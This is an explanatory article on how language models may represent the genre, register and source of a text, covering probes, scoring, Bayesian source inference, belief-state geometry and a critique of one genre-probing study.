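# How language models represent the genre, register and source of a text

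## Genre, register and source, and where a language model could hold them

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the kind of document the text belongs to. For example, the opening "If the key is missing," could appear in four documents and continue differently in each. A statute on vehicle licensing might continue "the holder shall notify the authority within seven days", a forum reply "check under the mat, mine turned up there lol", and a novel "he thought, then somebody has been in the house". In the documentation of a programming library, where a key is a label for looking up a stored value, the sentence might end "the function returns None". The statute and the documentation both continue with "the" and differ only from the second word on.

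Given only the opening, a predictor has to spread its probability over all four continuations, in proportion to how common each kind of document is. If the preceding paragraphs show that the text is a statute, the probabilities of "check" and "he" drop to almost zero. So a network that predicts well probably carries some record of what kind of document it is processing. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have looked for that record and tried to find out what form it takes and whether the network's predictions depend on it.

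### Register, genre, source

The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. People in conversation address each other directly, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. News writers address nobody in particular and rarely use these features. Register features occur throughout a text, so a few paragraphs from the middle are enough to recognise the register. Genre, in their scheme, concerns the conventions for structuring a whole text, such as how a letter opens and closes. For example, "Ok, see ya later" is a normal way to end a conversation but would be very strange at the end of a textbook. Genre markers like this may occur only once in a text.

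Here, register means the way language varies with the situation of use (legal prose, forum chat), and genre means a conventional kind of text, such as a fable, a news report or a patent. However, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Register Always Matters* that corpus linguists tend to use "register" and language-processing researchers "genre" for much the same categories.

A text's source is the collection or website it came from, such as GitHub or Wikipedia. Unlike genre and register, source is a fact about the text's history, and it need not show in the wording. If a company posts a press release on its own site and a news site republishes it, the two copies have the same genre and register but different sources.

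Genre, register and source often vary independently. A newspaper's website carries news reports, opinion columns, recipes and readers' comments, and recipes also appear on food blogs and supermarket pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted about 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each in a 200-billion-token sample of the web, and another 14.7 million domains with fewer. Learning a few dozen kinds of text is far more useful to a network than learning 14.7 million addresses, although the network may well represent a handful of very large sites individually.

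Topic is distinct from genre, register and source. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, where format covers a page's style, intent and venue and so is close to genre. They then measured how much one label reveals about the other, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and got about 0.10. When they grouped the same pages automatically, using numerical summaries from a separate network, the groups matched topic at 0.46 and format at only 0.13. Topic was the stronger signal, at least in that network's summaries, so a search for genre inside a language model could find topic instead.

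Where the differences among genre, register and source do not matter, "document type" serves as a cover term for all of them.

### CORE and the Pile

To look for document type inside a model, a researcher needs texts with labels on them. Two collections have supplied many of these labels.

The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) holds nearly 50,000 English web texts. Its compilers sampled the open web broadly instead of picking clear examples of each register. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) lists the eight upper-level registers: narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. Finer labels fall under these; news reports and personal blogs, for example, both come under narrative. Four human annotators judged each page, and it received every label that at least two of them chose. A page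 that two called narrative and two called opinion therefore carries both labels. Web pages do mix registers, so no classifier can score perfectly against labels that assign each page only one.

A newer version of the scheme adds machine translation, making nine main registers, and has 25 subregisters. An automatic classifier can now apply the scheme to web-scale training data, not just a small corpus. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that 27.1 per cent of English documents are informational description, 6.5 per cent interactive discussion and 1.8 per cent how-to. This imbalance matters for scoring, as discussed below.

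Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled *The Pile*, an 825-gibibyte training corpus, from 22 named subsets, so every document is labeled by source without anyone having to judge it. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia, a family of openly available models, on this corpus. Researchers can therefore test whether a Pythia model distinguishes the collections it learned from.

| Pile subset | Size (GiB) | Contents |
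|---|---|---|
| FreeLaw | 51 | Opinions of US federal and state courts |
| USPTO Backgrounds | 23 | Background sections of US patents |
| GitHub | 95 | Open-source code repositories |
| HackerNews | 4 | Comment threads, mostly on computing and start-ups |
| PubMed Abstracts | 19 | Abstracts of biomedical papers |
| Books3 | 101 | Books, fiction and nonfiction together |
| Pile-CC | 227 | Web pages of every kind |

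Nearly all the texts in the Pile's FreeLaw subset are court opinions, so identifying the source almost identifies the genre. Books3, however, puts novels and cookery books under the same label. The Pile also splits single genres across subsets. Research articles appear in both PubMed Central and PhilPapers, and novels appear in Books3, Project Gutenberg and BookCorpus2. How much we can learn about genre from a result on Pile subsets therefore depends on which subsets the experimenter used.

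### From tokens to a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that "Harvard" is one token for the Pythia models when a space comes before it, and two ("Har" and "vard") when none does. A model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens (only earlier ones in a next-token predictor), and the second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately.

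Neither part overwrites what was there before. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this out. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream at a given token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

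where $h_0$ is the list the model looked up for the token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ added. "Activations" is the general word for the numbers a model computes along the way. It covers the residual stream and also the values of the individual units inside the MLPs, the neurons.

The token "the" has the same starting list $h_0$ in a statute and in a novel. If the residual streams differ a few layers up, attention has carried the difference over from earlier tokens. So a record of document type, if there is one, can be present even at words that don't indicate the type by themselves.

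The simplest proposal for such a record is a direction, a fixed list of numbers $w$ that is as long as $h$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a projection score, written $w \cdot h$. For example, with three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model, let $w = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$. A token in a statute with $h = (2,\ 5,\ 1)$ scores $1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0$. A token in a novel with $h = (-1,\ 5,\ 0.5)$ scores $-0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = -0.2$. The middle entry of $h$ is large for both tokens but doesn't affect the score, because the middle entry of $w$ is zero, so the model can use it for something else. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes the general idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as the claim that a given property has one direction whose score rises and falls with the presence of that property in the text. A single neuron is a special case,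 a direction with only one non-zero entry. Researchers can also find directions without any labels by using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions.

Document type belongs to a whole passage, while activations belong to tokens. The usual bridge is to average $h$ over all the tokens of the passage. This fits well with directions, because the score of the average equals the average of the scores:

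$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t.$$

Gurnee and colleagues note that averaging over tokens cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, since both raise the average on French text. Averaging also favours register over genre in the linguists' sense. Pervasive features shift every token's score slightly in the same direction, whereas the "Dear Sir" at the start of a 200-token letter directly affects only two or three scores. Unless attention carries that clue forward to later tokens, it barely changes the average.

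The reason to expect activations to represent document type applies most directly to base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Assistant models, the kind behind chat products, are base models trained further on conversations and preferred answers. In use, most of the text they process sits inside a chat format, whatever its genre. A finding about a base model may also hold for an assistant model, but checking this takes a separate experiment.

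### Probes and how to score them

The standard way to find $w$ is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, while the model itself stays fixed. For court opinions, a researcher collects averaged activations from passages that are court opinions and passages that are not. An optimiser then picks $w$ and a threshold to put as many passages as possible on the correct side. The researcher tests the probe on passages not used in the fitting.

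This last step is essential. Activations have thousands of entries, and when there are more entries than passages, a linear probe can almost always separate the passages perfectly under any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Success on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the activations represent the labeled property.

Plain accuracy is a poor score when one class is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 held-out passages are court opinions, and the probe flags 12 passages, of which 8 really are. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are correct, is 8/12, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of court opinions that it caught, is 8/10, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

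$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73.$$

The probe's accuracy is higher, at 94 per cent, but a probe that never flagged anything would reach 90 per cent. That second probe's F1 would be zero, because it would identify no court opinions.

When there are several classes, many papers report macro F1, the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) merged the finer CORE labels into eight, the largest being news reports with 6,992 texts and the smallest instructional texts with 214. A classifier that always answered "news report" would be right for 30 per cent of the texts but have a macro F1 of about 0.06. However, the 214 instructional texts count as much as all the news reports together, so a few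 dozen passages can change the macro F1 considerably.

### Decodable, linear, used

A good probe score invites several conclusions of very different strength. Three claims need keeping apart.

**Document type is decodable.** This means that a classifier can predict the label from the activations, on new texts, better than chance. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only once one names the model, the place in the model, the property and the dataset. They give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes trained to tell "my" pieces from "yours" on the same network were 99 per cent accurate. The network did represent the pieces linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour.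 Similarly, CORE's categories come from people sorting web pages, and if a language model sorts text somewhat differently, a mediocre probe score may be due mostly to the choice of labels.

**It lies along a direction.** A successful linear probe is some evidence for this, but it shows only that a flat boundary separates these statutes from these novels. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a paper on image models, notes that classes can be separable without any consistent direction along which one could manipulate the concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three claims that researchers commonly combine under "linear": a simple probe can read the concept, pushing activations along a direction steers the output, and activations are sums of such directions. Each of these could hold without the others. For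 document type, the evidence would be more convincing if a $w$ fitted on one collection also separated statutes from novels in another, or if pages with two CORE labels scored between pages with only one of them. Linearity is not a safe default, since Lee and colleagues collect several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

**The model uses it.** A probe can detect register even if the model doesn't use it, because activations retain much of a text's wording. For example, a probe that picked up traces of "shall" and "herein" would recognise legal prose even if no later layer used that information. Researchers can test whether the model uses the score by removing it. If $w$ has length 1, replacing $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$ sets the score to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $w$ unchanged. In the toy example, this changes the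 statute token from $(2,\ 5,\ 1)$ to $(0.8,\ 5,\ -0.6)$. The model then continues from the altered activations. If it becomes worse at predicting statutes but not novels, that is good evidence that later layers were relying on the score. Worse predictions for every kind of text would be weak evidence, because almost any rough interference with a network has that effect.

A null result from this test is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction shown to influence a behaviour may be only one of several places where a model represents the concept behind it. Zeroing a single score could leave predictions unchanged because the same information reaches the output by another route.

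## Why predicting text calls for an estimate of its source

Suppose that every document in a training corpus comes from exactly one source. Write $s$ for the source, $x$ for the text so far and $y$ for a possible next token. The probability of $y$ then splits up by source:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(y \mid x, s)\, p(s \mid x).$$

The first factor, $p(y \mid x, s)$, is the prediction if the source were known. The second, $p(s \mid x)$, is the posterior over sources, meaning the probability of each source given the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "condition on the latent" and "infer latent", where a latent is anything hidden that shaped the text, such as a style.

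This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any text that has a source. It matters for language models because of the loss that training reduces, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the average loss reaches its minimum only if the model's probabilities equal the true $p(y \mid x)$ after every context. A network at that minimum would output exactly the weighted sum on the right, so it would behave as if it held a posterior over sources, whatever it computed internally.

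If two websites would continue every text in the same way, telling them apart doesn't improve a network's predictions. So the need to predict text is a reason to expect a network to represent genre and register, but to represent source only where it affects the wording.

### A dateline and a dragon

In a hypothetical corpus, half the documents are news, a fifth are fiction and the rest are forum threads. A new document opens with a dateline, such as "GENEVA, March 3", and mentions a dragon in the next line.

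| | News | Fiction | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of documents (prior) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a dateline | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after the dateline | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a dragon in the next line | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Posterior after the dragon | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

By Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the probability of a dateline gives 0.2, 0.004 and 0.003. Dividing each by their total, 0.207, gives the posteriors 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The update for the dragon repeats these two steps, starting from the new posteriors.

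The single word "dragon" has moved news from near-certainty to second place, because it is a hundred times more common in the fiction than in the news. The dateline still matters, since without it the dragon would have put fiction at 0.85 and news at 0.02. With both cues, the best prediction for the next token is a mix of roughly one third of a news predictor's output and two thirds of a fiction predictor's, with a little forum included. That seems sensible for a text that could be a fantasy novel containing a mock bulletin or a report from a film set.

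### Why a linear code is plausible

The same calculation is simpler in odds. News starts at 2.5 to 1 against fiction. The dateline multiplies the odds by 20 and the dragon divides them by 100, which leaves 0.5, or 1 to 2. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: $0.92 + 3.00 - 4.61 = -0.69$. In general, for cues $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are independent once the source is given,

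$$\log \frac{p(s \mid x)}{p(s' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(s)}{p(s')} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid s)}{p(x_i \mid s')}.$$

Adding a fixed amount for each cue assumes that the cues are independent, and real cues rarely are. One "herein" is strong evidence of legal prose, but after three of them a fourth adds little. The sum still holds if each term takes the earlier text into account, but a cue's weight then depends on what came before it.

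The residual stream is a running sum too. If one attention part detects the dateline and adds 3.00 units along some direction $w$, and another detects the dragon and subtracts 4.61 units along it, then the score $w \cdot h$ is the total of the evidence so far. Three sources need two such directions, one for news against fiction and one for forum against fiction, since the odds of news against forum follow from those. Estimating the source this way would take a transformer little computation.

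If models keep such tallies, adding a fixed vector to the activations should shift the log-odds by a constant, just as a different prior would. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports a pattern of this kind for personas. As the strength of the added vector grew, the rate of persona-matching answers rose along an S-shaped curve, which is how a straight line in log-odds looks when plotted as probability. The paper concentrates on a range of strengths where strengthening the vector only raises the rate.

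None of this proves that the code has to be linear. Training rewards only the output, so a network could store the cues separately and combine them late, in an MLP. A linear code could also represent probabilities instead of log-odds, since the mixture formula weights its predictions by probabilities. The probabilities 0.97 and 0.997 are close together, but they are 2.3 units apart in log-odds. For a yes-or-no question with two sources, the choice of scale hardly matters, because a threshold on one scale is also a threshold on the other, so a linear probe would work with either code.

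### Examples in a prompt as evidence

The best-known use of this argument is to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) consider the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". They argue that the model answers "Polish" because it has seen many short biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, and infers that the prompt follows the same pattern. Inferring such a pattern is close to inferring a genre.

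In their theory, each training document has a hidden "concept" that determines how its text develops. Given a prompt with $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one contains the factor $\exp(n \cdot r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ converges to a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. However, prompts join examples in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. In a real biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" seldom comes straight after "German". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds if each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove.

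The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. The researchers also trained real networks on a small artificial dataset. These networks learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger models did better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which doesn't follow from the theory. So two models can be equally good at predicting their training text on average and still differ in how well they infer what kind of text a prompt is.

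### Looking for the posterior in the activations

All of this concerns what a model outputs. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked inside the model for the inferred quantity, using topic as the hidden variable. De Finetti's theorem covers sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of the items. For those sequences, predicting the next item is equivalent to inferring a hidden distribution and averaging over it. Word order matters in text, but it matters little for topic. The same is roughly true of register, but order matters more for genre conventions.

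They first generated 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each from five topics, where a topic is a set of word probabilities and each document mixes the topics in different proportions. They trained a small transformer on these documents, then trained a linear probe to recover the proportions from the transformer's activations. The probe identified the main topic correctly for 82.8 per cent of documents when most had a dominant topic, and for 70.5 per cent when the mixtures were more even. A topic model of the kind that generated the data was correct for 87 and 79.6 per cent, respectively.

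Their baseline, a table of word vectors trained together with the probe and without a language model, scored 85.8 and 79.4 per cent. This is a weakness, because the words alone are enough to recover the topics and the probe could be doing the inference itself. To check this, they trained five transformers, each on data from a different set of topics, and tested whether probes could recover each set from each model's activations. The probes did well only on the topics that the model had trained on, which suggests that the transformers had organised their activations around those topics.

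Natural text has no true topic proportions, so they fitted a topic model with 20 topics and used its estimates as the target. On posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion groups, the probe agreed with the topic model's main topic for 61.4 per cent of documents with GPT-2 and 62.9 per cent with the chat version of Llama 2. A GPT-2 with random weights gave 27.3 per cent, and guessing would give 5 per cent. On Wikipedia articles, the best of the trained models reached 88.5 per cent and the random network 58.1 per cent. A probe of document type can therefore score well even on a network that has learned nothing, because such a network still passes on much of the wording. The probe was also more accurate at positions where the language model predicted the text better, even after they controlled for position and for the difficulty of the document, which is stronger evidence than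 the accuracy figures.

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024), Zhang, Li and Griffiths tested a case that is closer to a posterior over sources than topic proportions are. They drew points at random from one of 784 possible rectangles and trained a transformer to predict the next point. The posterior over rectangles is all the model needs to retain from the earlier points. A linear probe picked the right rectangle 87.3 per cent of the time after 20 points and 99.5 per cent after 50. When the rectangles had unequal widths, which made some harder to tell apart, the figures fell to 66 and 88.5 per cent.

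### A triangle in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific prediction. They generated sequences with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can work out the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities make up the observer's belief state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the machine is in a particular state.

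For one machine, Mess3, the belief states that an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal within a triangle. The transformer trained on its output had a 64-dimensional residual stream. A linear map from that stream to the triangle, fitted on a fifth of the data, reproduced the fractal on the rest. When the map was fitted with the belief states shuffled among the inputs, its output collapsed to a point in the centre, so fitting to fractal-shaped targets was not enough to produce the fractal.

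In Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so the network may just have been representing its own output. They differ in a second machine, RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. Distances between the belief states read from the network closely matched the true distances ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network was keeping distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token. The linear map could recover the full set of belief states only from all layers together, not from any single layer.

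Shai and colleagues also cite the clearest evidence that prediction doesn't require a linear code. A transformer with hand-set weights predicted RRXOR perfectly but had no linear representation of the belief states. Ordinary training tends to find a linear code, at least for small machines like these.

### Mixtures of several processes

In Mess3 and RRXOR, one machine produces all the data and its hidden state keeps changing. Document type, by contrast, usually stays fixed throughout a text, and the reader has to work out which of several machines is producing it. Riechers and colleagues studied this case and named "language, genre, author, and attitude" as successive layers of the ambiguity in written text.

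In one experiment, they trained transformers on sequences of tosses from a set of biased coins, with one coin per sequence, and then tested them on tosses of a fair coin. The theory predicts that the loss should first rise, because the first toss, whether heads or tails, makes a biased coin look more likely. The loss should then fall as later tosses correct this misleading early evidence, as in the dateline example. The trained networks followed the predicted curve.

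In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared transformers with an ideal predictor on an equal mix of three families of artificial sequences, all using the same 64 symbols. The ideal predictor weights the three families by their posterior probabilities. After four tokens, the loss of two-layer models was 0.019 to 0.020 bits per token above the ideal, and that of four-layer models was 0.005 bits or less above it. The study measured predictions, not activations, so it supports only the claim that the models behave as if they weight the families by posterior probability.

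They also tested a transformer on a source that was missing from its training. They trained it on one family, then scrambled the symbols so that the new sequences no longer fitted that family. The ideal predictor for the old family can only treat the new sequences as members of it, so its loss should stay at about 2.24 bits per token however long the sequences are. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.31 bits per token, and the ideal predictor's loss on the same sequences was 2.30. A posterior covers only the sources that a predictor has learned to include, so more text doesn't help if the right source is not among them.

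These were all purpose-built networks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language model has to infer both which process it is reading and which state that process is in. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also changed the activations within the subspace the probes had found. Predictions stayed about as good when the new activations matched a fitting belief state, but became much worse when they matched an unrelated one. This is evidence that the models use the belief states as well as represent them. But the researchers fitted the probes after 15,000 tokens, long after the models had settled on a process. The probes therefore recovered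 beliefs about the state within a known process, whereas inferring a document's type corresponds to inferring which process produced the text.

### How much text it takes

The posterior over sources settles faster when each token carries more evidence. Some cues rule out a source at once. In a toy corpus by Riechers and colleagues, half the sequences mention Mr. Dursley and half mention Mr. Wonka, so the first mention of either man identifies the source. Other sources share a vocabulary and differ only in frequencies, like two coins with different biases, and the posterior then settles gradually.

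The dateline raised the log-odds of news against fiction by 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If ordinary tokens each contribute 0.05 to 0.1 nats on average, it takes 30 to 60 of them to equal one dateline. The 0.05 to 0.1 range comes from an experiment by Jerpelea (2026) in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, discussed again below, and may not be typical of genres.

Classifiers trained to recognise registers provide some evidence from real documents. In *Machine Learning in Modeling Historical Registers*, Repo (2026) found that the beginnings of long eighteenth-century texts, including letters and court cases, were the most reliable part for predicting register. Conventional openings may explain some of this, but typical features, such as the interpersonal language of letters, persisted in later parts of the texts. These results concern how much information the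 text holds, and a base model may extract more or less of it than the classifiers did. The probes in the next section test how much a base model extracts, in one case from short literary excerpts.

If a label at the top of a text gives its source, a model doesn't have to read some of the text before it can identify the source. A model trained on texts labeled this way has less need to learn to infer the source. A later section describes experiments on this effect with artificial grammars.

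### From toy processes to web text

The machines that Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Nobody knows the hidden states behind web text, so nobody can compute the ideal posterior and compare it with a model's representation. A full belief state for natural language would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. Compression is less of a concern for document type alone, because a posterior over 25 subregisters needs only 24 of the stream's several thousand dimensions.

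Jerpelea used text that was closer to real text but still had a known hidden variable. Gemma-2-2B, a language model, generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, switching direction about every 20 tokens. The text looks more or less ordinary, and the hidden variable is the direction active at each token. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch to predict these documents. A linear probe on the transformer's activations matched the ideal posterior with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction for 57.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 76.2 per cent for an observer with full knowledge of the process.

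The tracking is real but well short of the near-perfect fits in the toy experiments. A control model, trained on text with the same eight directions but a different pattern of switching, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and little from knowledge of how the variable changes. This is mildly encouraging for document type, because identifying it mostly requires recognising such effects.

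For a large model and fully natural text, the evidence is thin. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of Gemma-2-9B that found 13 candidate groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It is harder to show that a position inside such a shape helps predict something that no single feature predicts. Three candidates passed a test of this for positions near the corners, and four passed for positions in the interior. The paper describes these results as preliminary evidence.

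Even with more realistic data, a model can predict well without tracking the hidden variable at all. In the study by Balcells and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. Only the probes and interventions suggested that the model was doing more than that. A language model could likewise have one rule that makes "officials" more likely after a dateline and another that makes "sword" more likely after a dragon. With enough such rules, its predictions would come close to those of the mixture formula, even if no part of the network represented "news" or "fiction".

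Some evidence suggests that training favours representing variables separately rather than jointly. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five independent hidden processes. Tracking the processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10 in total. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. Even when added noise made separate tracking less accurate, the networks learned it first and moved away from it only later. Since format and topic are only loosely related on the web, a model might well represent them separately too.

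The variables that a network separates may not be the ones people have names for. A network could have one direction for addressing the reader, another for past-tense narration and a third for invented names, and fiction could be the region where these three take certain values together. A linear probe for fiction could then score well by combining all three, even if the model had no single variable for fiction.

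## Reading genre and register from activations with trained classifiers

The experiments with a known hidden variable mostly used artificial data. For natural text, the simplest test is to feed an existing language model passages of known types and train classifiers to predict the type from its activations. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did this for genre with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Their best classifiers reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. Interpreting these scores requires knowing where the texts came from and what else could have produced the scores.

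### Model-written paragraphs and web pages

Mistral-7B-Instruct, the assistant version of the model, wrote the texts in the first dataset. The researchers composed 68 prompts meant to draw out different kinds of text. Mistral-7B-Instruct then wrote similar prompts, bringing the total to 669, and answered each one in up to 500 tokens. The prompts included requests for a tale about a person who builds a machine that predicts the future and for a C++ class representing a geometric shape. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labeled each chunk with one of five categories or "other". People then reviewed the labels and removed the wrong ones.

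The labels describe individual paragraphs rather than whole texts. In the tale about the machine, GPT-4 Turbo labeled most paragraphs narrative but the one about the gears and pendulums explanatory. Mistral-7B also processed each chunk separately, so nothing in the input showed that the gears belonged to a story. The categories are therefore closer to what a passage does than to genre in the linguists' sense.

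The second dataset is the eight-category version of CORE, with a single label for each text.

| Model-written chunks | Number | CORE texts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | 1,159 | News report | 6,992 |
| Explanatory | 699 | Informational | 5,917 |
| Speech | 548 | Opinion | 4,594 |
| Narrative | 542 | Sports report | 1,975 |
| Code | 290 | Personal blog | 1,849 |
| | | Persuasion | 950 |
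| | | Discussion | 832 |
| | | Instructional | 214 |

For each text, the researchers recorded the residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs at every layer, and averaged them over the tokens. They trained classifiers on four fifths of the texts and tested them on the rest. To do this, they used Lazy Predict, a software library that runs many standard classifiers on the same data with default settings. They then repeated the experiment with a copy of Mistral-7B that had random parameters.

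The best score was 0.98 on the model-written chunks and 0.71 on CORE. On both datasets, the trained network gave better scores than the random one, and the scores rose with depth.

### What the random network rules out

A probe can do better on a trained network than on a random one by counting words. Better performance on the trained network therefore doesn't prove that the probe is reading true representations rather than spurious correlations, contrary to what Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues reasoned.

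Write $e_v$ for the vector that the model looks up for vocabulary item $v$, and $f_v$ for the share of the passage's tokens that are $v$. Before the first layer, the average over the passage is $\sum_v f_v\, e_v$, and a linear probe gives it the score

$$w \cdot \bar{h}_0 = \sum_v f_v\, (w \cdot e_v).$$

Before the first layer, the probe's score is a word count in which each word $v$ has weight $w \cdot e_v$, the dot product of the probe's weight vector and the word's embedding. A probe with positive weights on "stir" and "preheat" would recognise many recipes from the embeddings alone. Each layer adds its output to the embeddings, so much of the word count can usually still be recovered from later layers.

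In a random network the vectors $e_v$ are unrelated, so a probe has to learn the weight of each word from examples that contain it. Training gives related words similar vectors, so a probe trained on recipes containing "stir" will also respond to "whisk". A probe on the trained network would therefore score higher even if both probes only counted words. In the topic experiments by Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, a plain table of word vectors did slightly better than the transformer's activations.

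The researchers describe the advantage of trained over random networks as surprisingly small, and they think the probes rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features.

A better control would be a classifier given the same texts but no activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes one, although it studies authorship, not genre. The study fitted a probe that separates AI-written from human-written news using a base model's activations, then applied it unchanged to chats. It compared the probe's scores with the answers of models fine-tuned (trained further) on correctly labeled news. Any classifier that can recognise AI-written news might agree with those answers, so the study also tried two that use only the text, one based on short word sequences and the other on character sequences. The probe's scores helped predict the models' answers even after accounting for the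 two text classifiers. So activations can hold usable information about where a text came from that simple text statistics miss. Nobody has run this comparison for the genre categories.

### How far to trust the two scores

Both figures are the best of many scores, since every classifier ran on every layer. The researchers had no separate set of texts for choosing the best classifier and layer, so luck on the test texts inflates the top score. The effect is probably small. Even in CORE's instructional category, the most sensitive with about 43 test texts, one more correct answer raises the macro F1 by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Luck could add a point or two but could not account for most of the 0.71.

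The scores are also much stronger evidence that genre can be decoded from the activations than that it lies along a direction. The paper's conclusion refers to linear probes, but its methods section uses the broader term "shallow learning classifiers". Lazy Predict's standard set includes decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which don't need a flat boundary between classes. The text of the paper doesn't name the classifier behind either top score, so it is unclear whether either classifier was linear.

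The 0.98 result has further problems. An assistant model asked for a tale writes a very typical one, and the story about the machine, for example, begins "Once upon a time". Such texts are easier to classify than what people write for their own purposes. Another language model assigned the labels, and it may have relied on the same obvious cues. The 669 prompts produced 3,914 chunks, about six each, and the paper doesn't mention keeping chunks from the same answer together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If paragraphs from one story ended up in both sets, a probe could have scored well by recognising details such as a character's name.

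The researchers chose the model that wrote the texts partly because its activations were accessible, so the network they probed was probably the assistant version too. If so, the model was reading text much like its own output, and the score might be lower for a base model reading human text.

### Better scores in deeper layers

The probes' improvement with depth is stronger evidence than their advantage over probes on the random network. Because the word count is fully available before the first layer, improvement at later layers probably means that the layers in between have made something easier for the probes to read. This could be a representation of the category itself or the meanings of phrases that indicate the category.

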